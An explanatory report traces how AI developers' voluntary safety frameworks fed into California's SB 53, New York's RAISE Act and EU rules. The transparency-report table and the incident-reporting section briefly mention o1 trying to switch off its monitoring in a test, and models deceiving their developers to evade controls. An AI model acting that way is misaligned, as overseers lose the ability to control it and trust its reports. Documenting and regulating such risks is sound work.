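# How leading AI developers' safety practices became legal requirements in California, New York and the EU

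## Company safety frameworks and the laws that followed them

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. No law required these documents. California and the European Union have since begun to require developers of the most advanced models to manage severe risks and explain how they do it, and New York will do so from January 2027. How much lawmakers took from the companies, and whether law is the main way one developer's restraint comes to bind its competitors, depends on what the companies had originally promised.

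"Severe" has a narrow meaning in these frameworks. Anthropic (2023) limited its policy to events that a model directly causes, that would not have happened without it, and that reach the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It dealt with bias, misinformation and privacy elsewhere. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sets the same threshold for financial damage but a vaguer one for harm to people, requiring severe harm to many individuals or their deaths.

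### What the first frameworks contained

All three companies started from capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely adapted from the biosafety levels under which US laboratories handle pathogens, and placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe beyond what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. A model also belonged at ASL-3 if further training worth less than 1% of the original cost would bring out the dangerous ability, because a thief with a stolen copy could use that much training to remove its learned refusals.

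OpenAI graded models low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. A model scored "high" on CBRN if, for instance, it gave people with only basic training in a relevant field enough help to create such a threat. Google DeepMind (2024) identified the main paths by which a model could cause harm and defined each "Critical Capability Level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause harm by one of those paths. Its domains were autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, with one level for a model that could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory. The two companies' lists overlapped, but only OpenAI tracked persuasion. OpenAI described its own thresholds as speculative.

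A threshold is useful only if somebody checks whether a model has crossed it, and developers cannot test continuously. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. It promised to run tests after every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed to set its warning threshold about six times lower in effective compute than the level at which a model would become dangerous. If the warning threshold is W and the dangerous level is 6W, a model tested just below W would be tested again just below 4W, before it reached 6W. The scheme works if capability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute and the testers bring out everything the model can do. Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on a model's capabilities.

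OpenAI chose to test at a shorter interval, every doubling of effective compute, and promised to include versions of each model that it had fine-tuned for misuse, without safeguards. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. A sixfold interval leaves no margin unless the tests trigger a warning earlier than Anthropic's did.

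A framework is supposed to say what the company must do when a test shows that a model has reached a danger threshold, and the documents differed most on this point. Anthropic separated the danger of possessing a model, which someone might steal, from the danger of letting people use it. Before training an ASL-3 model, it would strengthen its security until criminals and terrorists were unlikely to be able to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and states could do so only at significant expense. Before deploying one, it would have world-class experts try to get catastrophic help from the model, and they would have to fail. If a test showed that a model had reached the threshold before the security was ready, Anthropic would pause training. OpenAI based its limits on the risk that remained after safeguards. It would deploy a model only if that risk was "medium"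 or below and develop it further only if the risk was "high" or below. Limiting release to trusted users could count as a safeguard.

Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework was looser. It listed the abilities the company considered dangerous and described five levels of security and four of deployment safeguards, but it left matching safeguards to thresholds for a later version. If the safeguards lagged behind a model's abilities, the company would put the model on hold or "implement additional protocols".

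The last element is internal governance, meaning who inside the company reviews the evidence and makes decisions. Anthropic appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer, who would report each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with the power to elect some of the directors. The board had to approve changes to the policy. OpenAI created a Safety Advisory Group to review evidence from a dedicated Preparedness team. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive named, would then decide, with or without the group's advice, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI also promised independent audits of its evaluations, at intervals that the advisory group or the company's leaders would choose. Google DeepMind's first version set up no governance body. All three companies set their own thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results, and no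 outsider could stop a release.

Anthropic's policy also contained some more modest promises that later became important to legislators. Anthropic promised to publish a model card for each significant new model, describing its abilities, limits and test results. OpenAI calls its version a system card. Anthropic also promised to build a channel for staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously, and to share information about vulnerabilities and incidents with other labs once it had ASL-3 models.

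### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its safety framework, the UK and South Korean governments, hosts of an AI summit in Seoul, announced that sixteen companies had agreed to write frameworks of their own. The signatories to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) came from North America, Europe, the Gulf and East Asia, and included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.

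Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it would keep risk below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to assign responsibilities internally and to be open about how they were carrying out these commitments, apart from sensitive details. The commitments have much the same outline as the three existing frameworks, and the same weaknesses. Each company would define its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and could change its approach later as long as it published its reasons. The text contains no penalty for missing the deadline.

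Several companies missed the deadline. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, keeps a public index of these frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025 it listed twelve, ten from the original sixteen signatories and the others from Magic and Nvidia. Of the remaining six signatories, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published none, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

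*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the same total of twelve developers, with Anthropic first and eleven others following. All twelve therefore had a framework just before California's law, the first of the two state statutes, took effect. The European duties began earlier, in August 2025, but the companies' policies already had common elements by then. METR (2025) compared the policies that March and found capability thresholds, evaluations, and security and deployment safeguards tied to those thresholds.

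### The race to the top, and what a law adds

Anthropic always meant its policy to have readers outside the company. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from around the time of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, it said it wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) expresses the hope that it will be a prototype for other companies and might inform regulators about good practice.

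The race-to-the-top claim is that one developer's higher safety standards lead its rivals to raise theirs. In theory, a leading company would show that a costly safeguard is affordable by adopting it and staying competitive. Customers, employees and governments would then ask other companies why they lack it, and those companies would find it easier to match the standard than to keep explaining.

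There is some evidence that companies imitated one another. OpenAI credited other organisations' Responsible Scaling Policies in its own framework and urged the rest of the industry to adopt something similar, and Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The count of twelve companies with frameworks is weaker evidence, because only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one when the Seoul summit opened. The other nine wrote theirs after governments had begun collecting commitments with deadlines. Publishing a framework also doesn't show that a company's models are any safer.

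Codification means writing a practice that companies followed voluntarily into law, or into an official way of showing compliance with law. It strengthens a race to the top because a law also applies to developers that never made a commitment or didn't keep one, and because developers can't withdraw from it at will. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's best-known feature, the commitment to pause, without needing anyone's permission. To escape a legal duty, a developer has to persuade a legislature or a court, or stop doing whatever brings it under the law.

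Anthropic now keeps its voluntary commitments and its legal obligations in separate documents. According to its Transparency Hub, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy California's SB 53 and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) remains voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it. Anthropic can change the RSP as it likes, but it can change the compliance framework only within what the statutes allow. This distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because a law can require a company to have a framework and still leave most of the contents to the company.

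### The three legal instruments

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, it requires the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework and report serious incidents to the state.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The legislature did so in 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

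In the EU, the binding law is the AI Act, which has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025 and places heavier duties on providers of the most advanced ones. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet those duties. A company that doesn't sign the Code must comply with the Act in some other way. The Code's safety chapter asks signatories for a "Safety and Security Framework", the European name for much the same kind of safety framework.

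| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Leading US developers make safety commitments at the White House | Voluntary |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first RSP | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | Six companies publish outlines of their safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit | Voluntary |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework (Beta) | Voluntary |
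| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | Voluntary |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | Voluntary |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force, with its duties to follow in stages | Binding |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, an earlier California bill on frontier models | Never became law |
| February 2025 | The summit in France, the Seoul deadline for frameworks | Voluntary |
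| July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice | Voluntary route to compliance |
| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | Binding |
| September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 | Statute, not yet in force |
| December 2025 | Governor Hochul signs the RAISE Act | Statute, not yet in force |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Binding |
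| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic publishes version 3.0 of the RSP, without the pause commitment | Voluntary |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the general-purpose duties begins | Binding |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect | Binding |

### Three grades of evidence for borrowing

The order of events in the table suggests, but does not prove, that lawmakers copied the companies. Williams and Freund come close to that claim when they write that the frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European rules. They may well be right, but they were not among the drafters and cite no drafting record. The evidence that a law took a given duty from company practice varies in strength.

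Documented borrowing, the best grade, means that someone who wrote or passed the law, or an official text that accompanies it, credits company practice as the source of the duty. A bill analysis that cites the companies' frameworks would qualify, but a company's own claim that it inspired the law would not.

Resemblance is weaker evidence of influence. In these cases a legal duty matches something developers were already doing, and the dates fit, but no record shows that the drafters took it from them. The drafters may have copied the developers, or both may have drawn on the same earlier source, of which there were several. Anthropic designed its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (later METR) were developing, and of "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US. The policy's ASL-2 measures overlapped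 heavily with what companies had promised the White House two months earlier. A statute may therefore resemble the RSP because both drew on METR's idea, or because Anthropic drew on governments' proposals.

The remaining grade covers duties that no developer had taken on voluntarily before the law imposed them. These duties cannot have come from company practice, even if other parts of the same statute did. They also require something new of the leading developers, whereas duties that copy those developers' existing conduct add little to their burden and fall mainly on their rivals.

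## How California wrote company practice into SB 53

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a law on frontier models. His first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024. In *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, a news item from the security professionals' association ASIS International, Wiener calls the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that the large AI companies had already made. This is documented borrowing, but only for SB 1047 as a whole. Wiener does not tie any particular clause to a company's promise, and the bill's findings do not mention company frameworks.

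### The protocol in SB 1047 and the veto

The central duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was for developers to write a "safety and security protocol" before training a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The protocol had to set out a testing procedure, explain how the tests allowed for later changes to the model, describe when the developer would shut the model down, and make compliance a condition of training the model, running it or giving outsiders access. Senior staff had to be responsible for carrying it out. The developer had to review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy, and publish any major change within 30 days.

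Anthropic's RSP has counterparts to most of this, including the conditions on training, the responsible officer and the allowance for later fine-tuning. Apart from Wiener's general remark, the only evidence of a connection is this similarity.

Unlike the RSP, SB 1047 set the standard in law rather than leaving it to the developer. A developer had to write a protocol that, if followed, would satisfy its legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, even if its protocol allowed the release. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance each year.

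Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law focused on the largest ones could give the public a "false sense of security". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also quotes his complaint that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". Newsom accepted that California might need to act without Congress, but Legal Dive, a legal news site, quotes him as saying that any such law had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

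Those complaints were about which models the bill covered and how good the evidence was, not about making developers write and publish their safety protocols. SB 53 brought that requirement back. More surprisingly, it also reused the threshold of 10^26 operations, but replaced the training cost test with a company revenue test for the heavier duties.

### What the expert group took from the companies

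On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had recruited experts to advise the state. Their leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and finished in June. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), took no position on any bill but offered principles, summed up as "trust but verify".

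Developers know more about their own models than anyone else, so the state should use that knowledge by having them publish it. But companies also have reasons to slant what they publish, so outsiders need ways to check it. The group used historical examples to argue for these checks. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company told the public that such projections were speculative, and tobacco companies paid for research that made the harm from smoking look uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues added that they did not assume AI companies had the same motives.

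They discussed company safety frameworks at three points. They observed that many developers had published frameworks with thresholds that would trigger action, and that only time would show whether the companies lived up to them. They also recommended incentives for developers to "create and follow through on" the practices in those frameworks, which is close to what SB 53 later required. In a chapter on which developers a law should cover, they suggested that the frameworks could help the industry agree on which risks to track and how to measure them, calling this "an industry-inspired pathway that can inform governance". That suggestion concerned how to decide who falls under a law, and did not propose making the frameworks compulsory.

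The California Report's reference list includes six system cards and model cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but none of the companies' safety frameworks. The report uses the cards as evidence that risks were growing. It quotes Anthropic's February 2025 judgement that its next model might well need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and Google's finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. The report therefore took the companies' thresholds from documents that reported test results.

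Bommasani and colleagues also explained why voluntary disclosure was not enough. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they made public, and they averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about safeguards. The group argued that mandatory disclosure would add little burden, since companies already produced most of the information for their own use. Once outsiders could compare and verify safety practices, a company that cut corners would attract scrutiny, which would produce a "race to the top". Anthropic had hoped voluntary policies would have a similar effect, but the group expected it only after the state required disclosure.

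### From the report to the statute

Wiener then revised SB 53 to follow the working group's recommendations more closely (Tran, 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*). The bill's opening findings credit the group by name and reproduce several of its principles nearly word for word (California Legislature, 2025, *Senate Bill No. 53*).

In one of those principles, Bommasani and colleagues listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as the key instruments of transparency. The legislature kept the sentence in SB 53's findings but removed third-party evaluations.

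In another finding, lettered (l), the legislature declares that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" the writing, use and publication of frontier AI frameworks "as an industry best practice". It adds that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently, so reporting must become mandatory. This documents that the legislature drew on company practice, and is better evidence of it than the judgement of commentators. Tran, for example, writes that the duties formalise what Anthropic and a few others already did, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* makes much the same point. However, the finding names no company and covers frameworks themselves, so it doesn't show where each of the other duties came from.

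Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto.

### The published framework

Under SB 53 a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten topics. Several follow the 2023 policies: capability thresholds, safeguards that depend on test results, a review before deployment, security for model weights, and internal governance. The statute permits "multiple-tiered thresholds", such as Anthropic's existing safety levels and OpenAI's four risk grades. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, and OpenAI had promised in 2023 to have its evaluations independently audited. The other topics include the use of recognised standards, the handling of incidents, and the risks of using a model inside the company, such as the risk that it evades human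 oversight.

Finding (l) is documentary evidence that SB 53's duty to have and publish a framework was borrowed from company practice, but for the individual topics the evidence is only their resemblance to that practice. Some of the statute's language came from Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risks, and SB 1047's definition of the safety and security protocol opened with the same five words.

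The most important words in the duty are "comply with", because they make it a violation of California law for a large frontier developer to break its own framework. When Anthropic departed from its RSP, it risked only its reputation. Now, if a framework says that the company will not deploy a model above a certain threshold without a given safeguard, deploying without that safeguard is illegal. A company can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. The Seoul signatories had also promised to explain changes, and SB 1047 had the same 30-day limit, so the rule has at least two possible sources.

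The framework must also cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The closest company precedent is Anthropic's promise, in its RSP, to have certain security measures in place before training an ASL-3 model. SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to have reasonable protections, taking into account attackers that included state-backed hackers. SB 53 sets no minimum. It requires developers to describe their security and follow that description, so a company that describes weak protections only has to maintain those. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that the G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments both covered the security of weights. The drafters could have found the idea there, so SB 53 resembles the RSP on this point but may not have drawn on it.

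### A transparency report beside two system cards

Of SB 53's requirements, the transparency report most closely matches an existing company practice, publishing system cards. A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include some basic facts, and large frontier developers must add four summaries about catastrophic risk.

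The comparison with what leading companies were already doing comes mostly from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. The item on outsiders comes from OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model. Bommasani and colleagues drew on both.

| What SB 53 requires in the report | What the cards already contained |
|---|---|
| Summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments made under the developer's framework | Anthropic reported on Claude Opus 4's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, a danger its RSP tells it to test for |
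| Results of those assessments | The model could help users reach biological knowledge with dangerous uses and find sources of nuclear-grade uranium. Anthropic could not rule out that it needed ASL-3 safeguards |
| How far third-party evaluators were involved | OpenAI reported a test that built on outside researchers' work, in which o1 tried to switch off its monitoring 5% of the time |
| Other steps taken to fulfil the framework | Anthropic added the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 |
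| Website, means of contact, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Mostly product information. Anthropic's 2023 promise to publish model cards did not mention a contact channel or a list of languages |

On the four summaries, the law added almost nothing to what these two companies published, and in some respects it requires less. A summary of results need not include figures such as o1's 5%, or enough detail for anyone else to repeat a test. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat their tests. A developer with little to report could arguably satisfy SB 53 with a few paragraphs stating which assessments it ran, that the model fell below the thresholds, and that no outsider took part.

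The law does add a deadline, a penalty and rules for redaction. A developer may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. These rules matter most for companies that had reported little. Tran gives the example of xAI, which was criticized for its opaque safety testing and lack of public reports.

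The best evidence of where SB 53's transparency report duty came from is a clause that deems a developer compliant if it includes the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card". The clause does not prove that cards inspired the duty. The White House and G7 commitments already called for public transparency reports, and *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, a 2024 paper by Bommasani and several co-authors, may be the source of the name. Still, the drafters plainly had company cards in mind when they defined how to comply. It seems fair to call the form of the duty a documented borrowing from company practice and to treat the origin of its name as open.

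### Reports to the state

Two duties run to the state's Office of Emergency Services and have much weaker roots in company practice.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal ..." of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The summaries are confidential. No developer's framework from 2023 or early 2024 promised regular reports of this kind to a state agency. Anthropic's RSP provided for quarterly reports, but to the company's own board and trustees. The Seoul signatories agreed to share more detail with trusted parties, including their home governments, but did not commit to a schedule or to covering internal use specifically.

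SB 53's duty to report on models used inside the developer is one of those with no real voluntary precedent, and it more likely came from the California Report. The report argued that oversight should reach such models, and compared the matter to biosecurity, where governments regulate laboratory research that may never lead to a public release. The statute requires a developer to send a summary of "any assessment" it makes, but does not say how often it must make one, which the developer's own framework has to cover.

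The incident reporting rules come more clearly from outside the industry. A frontier developer must report "any critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Anthropic's promise to share incident information with other laboratories only loosely resembles this duty to tell the government. Bommasani and colleagues drew on aviation, vaccines and cybersecurity, where public bodies already collect such reports. They recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, so that minor reports did not bury serious ones, and pairing compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. SB 53 does both, and lets members of the public file reports.

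SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident could delay warnings about stolen frontier model weights. A theft counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so the state might not learn of it until someone had used the model to hurt people, although a warning would be most useful at the time of the theft. SB 1047 would have required the developer to report the theft to the Attorney General within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. SB 53 does not require injury when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls. Such deception counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

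### Whistleblowers and false statements

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which staff can report dangers anonymously. The person who reports gets a monthly update, and directors and officers see the reports each quarter. The closest company precedent is the anonymous channel promised in Anthropic's 2023 policy, but the wording comes from SB 1047, which had the same phrase, monthly updates and quarterly reports.

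Company misconduct probably influenced this duty at least as much as company example. Tran traces the momentum for whistleblower rules to May 2024, when OpenAI faced a backlash for pressing departing employees to sign agreements that would have stopped them criticising the company. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to use any policy or contract to keep covered staff from reporting serious dangers to the authorities. This prohibition responds to a bad practice, and legislators could have thought of it without a company leading the way. The evidence that the internal reporting channel came from company practice is its resemblance to the RSP, but another explanation is at least as good.

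SB 53's reporting channel and its framework duty reinforce each other. Bommasani and colleagues had noticed that many existing whistleblower protections cover only reports of lawbreaking. Breaking a company policy is not usually illegal, so an employee who revealed that a company had released a model in breach of its own safety policy might have had no protection. SB 53 makes it illegal for large frontier developers to break their frameworks, and it protects covered employees who report violations of the act, including breaches of a framework.

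SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover fewer people than SB 1047's would have. The earlier bill covered employees generally, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. SB 53's protections cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Other staff, such as an engineer outside the safety teams who discovers a breach of the framework, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

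The ban on false statements has no counterpart in the early frameworks. A frontier developer may not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. SB 1047 had prohibited misleading statements about a developer's protocol, but only where they already violated some other state law. The SB 53 rule applies to the kinds of safety claims that companies were already publishing voluntarily. A system card that overstates how carefully the company tested a model was an embarrassment in 2024, and may be a violation if SB 53 covers the model.

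### What the final text left out

SB 53 omits most of what SB 1047 would have imposed on companies from outside. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the required capacity for a full shutdown, the annual audit, and the Attorney General's power to seek damages, but keeps civil penalties. In its findings, which create no obligations, the legislature still says that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care".

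Some of these cuts came during the 2025 session. According to the law firm Steptoe, the law followed more restrictive proposals earlier that session, and the initial ones would have included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain systems. Winshell (2025), in the local news report *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, writes that safety and liability provisions were traded away and that the bill grew weaker after technology companies lobbied. The sequence alone does not prove that the lobbying caused the cuts.

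It is hard to find an official reason why SB 53 does not require outside audits, because the California Report called third-party assessment "essential." The report also supported legal protection for independent researchers who test models without the developer's permission, similar to the protection security researchers have when they look for software flaws. SB 53 contains no such protection. It requires a developer only to describe its approach to using outside assessors and to state how far they were involved in assessing each model, and it allows the developer to state that they were not involved.

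Still, there were reasonable arguments for waiting to require audits. People who commented on the draft report said that third-party evaluation was immature and that evaluators lacked common standards and struggled to get access to models. An annual audit under those conditions might have established very little. The report also valued evaluators with no commercial ties to the developer, whereas SB 1047 would have had developers hire their own auditors. These arguments weigh against SB 1047's audit, but they don't explain why the legislature left out the protection for researchers, which would have burdened developers less.

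The reasons for dropping liability are easier to reconstruct. Newsom had rejected strict standards that applied regardless of how anyone used a model. Tran reads SB 53 as a compromise between people who want to speed AI up, people who fear catastrophe and people who think catastrophe a distraction from present harms. On this reading, all three groups could accept compulsory disclosure because it produces evidence without telling companies how to build models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer, Cuéllar and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, similarly defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. (Cuéllar joined Anthropic after finishing his work on the publication.) The paper also credits SB 53 with giving government bodies the power to check companies' claims, but the law's text supports that only in part. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews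 reports, and the Attorney General can sue, but neither gains the power to inspect a model or run its own tests.

SB 53 also left out a provision of SB 1047 that would have made one developer's higher standards count against its rivals. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court applying SB 1047 could have considered whether its safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with comparably powerful models. If Anthropic had tightened its protocol, a court could more easily have found a rival with a weaker one negligent. The comparison would not have been conclusive, and companies might have responded by keeping their protocols vague or by avoiding getting ahead of each other. SB 53 instead requires a developer to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which do not yet include a practice that only the leading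 developer follows.

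## How New York's RAISE Act was rewritten to follow California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill was stricter than SB 53 and closer to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. Governor Hochul agreed to sign it only if the legislature then replaced most of it with California's text. The rewritten law takes effect in January 2027.

### The bill that passed in June 2025

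Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, and both houses passed it on 12 June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "large developer" as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The definition also covered models made by distillation, which means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the computing for that step cost over $5 million.

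Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of "critical harm". This meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human involvement. The protocol also had to describe cybersecurity measures and testing procedures, and name senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, review the protocol every year and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

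The bill also prohibited a developer from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Deploy" included most uses of a model by its own developer, so a company could not have avoided the ban by keeping a dangerous model in-house. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court to order a developer to comply.

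Several of these duties had precedents in company practice. Anthropic had appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer and tested what a thief might do with a stolen model after further training. The New York bill similarly required a developer's safety protocol to consider whether somebody could modify the model to make it more dangerous. OpenAI had promised not to deploy models above a certain level of risk. But the companies judged their own models against their own thresholds, while New York's Attorney General could have asked a court to decide whether a risk was unreasonable. The distillation rule, the fines and the duty to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours had no real precedent in the early frameworks.

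The New York bill resembles California's SB 1047 more closely than it resembles any company document. Both bills define a safety protocol as "documented technical and organizational protocols", combine a threshold of 10^26 operations with a $100 million cost test, require test records that allow the tests to be repeated, ban releases that pose unreasonable risk, and give developers 72 hours to report incidents. Copying is the obvious explanation for these similarities, though the texts alone can't prove it.

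The New York State Senate's first print of the bill, from March 2025, was stricter, with an annual independent audit, protection for employees who raised concerns, and fines of up to 5% of a developer's training costs, or 15% for repeat violations. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, lists the audit and the employee protections among the provisions removed in the 2026 rewrite, but the legislature had already dropped them before it passed the bill.

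### From the June bill to the final act

The legislature did not send the bill to Hochul until 9 December 2025, according to Open States, a site that tracks state legislation. By then SB 53 was law. Citing two people who had seen Hochul's edits, Lapowsky reported that month in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that she wanted to replace the bill's entire text with SB 53's wording, with minimal changes. One of the two complained that a law "always meant to be a floor" would become the ceiling. Other objections were to the loss of particular provisions, such as the distillation rule, which the legislature had included to cover the Chinese company DeepSeek. The sources also said that the proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had asked.

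On 19 December, Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature promptly change it, a New York practice called the chapter amendment. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), she wrote that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The changes she had agreed with the legislature included published frameworks with standardised criteria and incident reports within 72 hours.

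The new text is more specific about what a developer must disclose, which fits her complaint about vagueness. But it no longer sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. The legislature could have defined "unreasonable risk" if its vagueness had been the only problem.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes Hochul as saying that the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework" and creates a common benchmark for the leading technology states. Some terms ended up stricter than proposed during the negotiations. Berman and Oberfield report that a strong push for California's 15-day reporting deadline failed, and the maximum fine for repeat violations, which Lapowsky had reported as $1 million in the governor's draft, ended up at $3 million.

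Gounardes introduced the agreed amendment on 8 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced the article that Hochul had signed in December, and moved the effective date to 1 January 2027. The Assembly passed the amendment on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The stricter December act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after signature, so it appears to have been nominally in force for about a week.

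The legislature does not seem to have changed the act since. *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), in the Senate's online statute book, dates the latest revision to 3 April 2026.

The table compares the three texts. Its entries on California's penalties and agencies are based on *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a commentary by Morrison Foerster, another law firm.

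| | Passed bill (June 2025) | Amended act (March 2026) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
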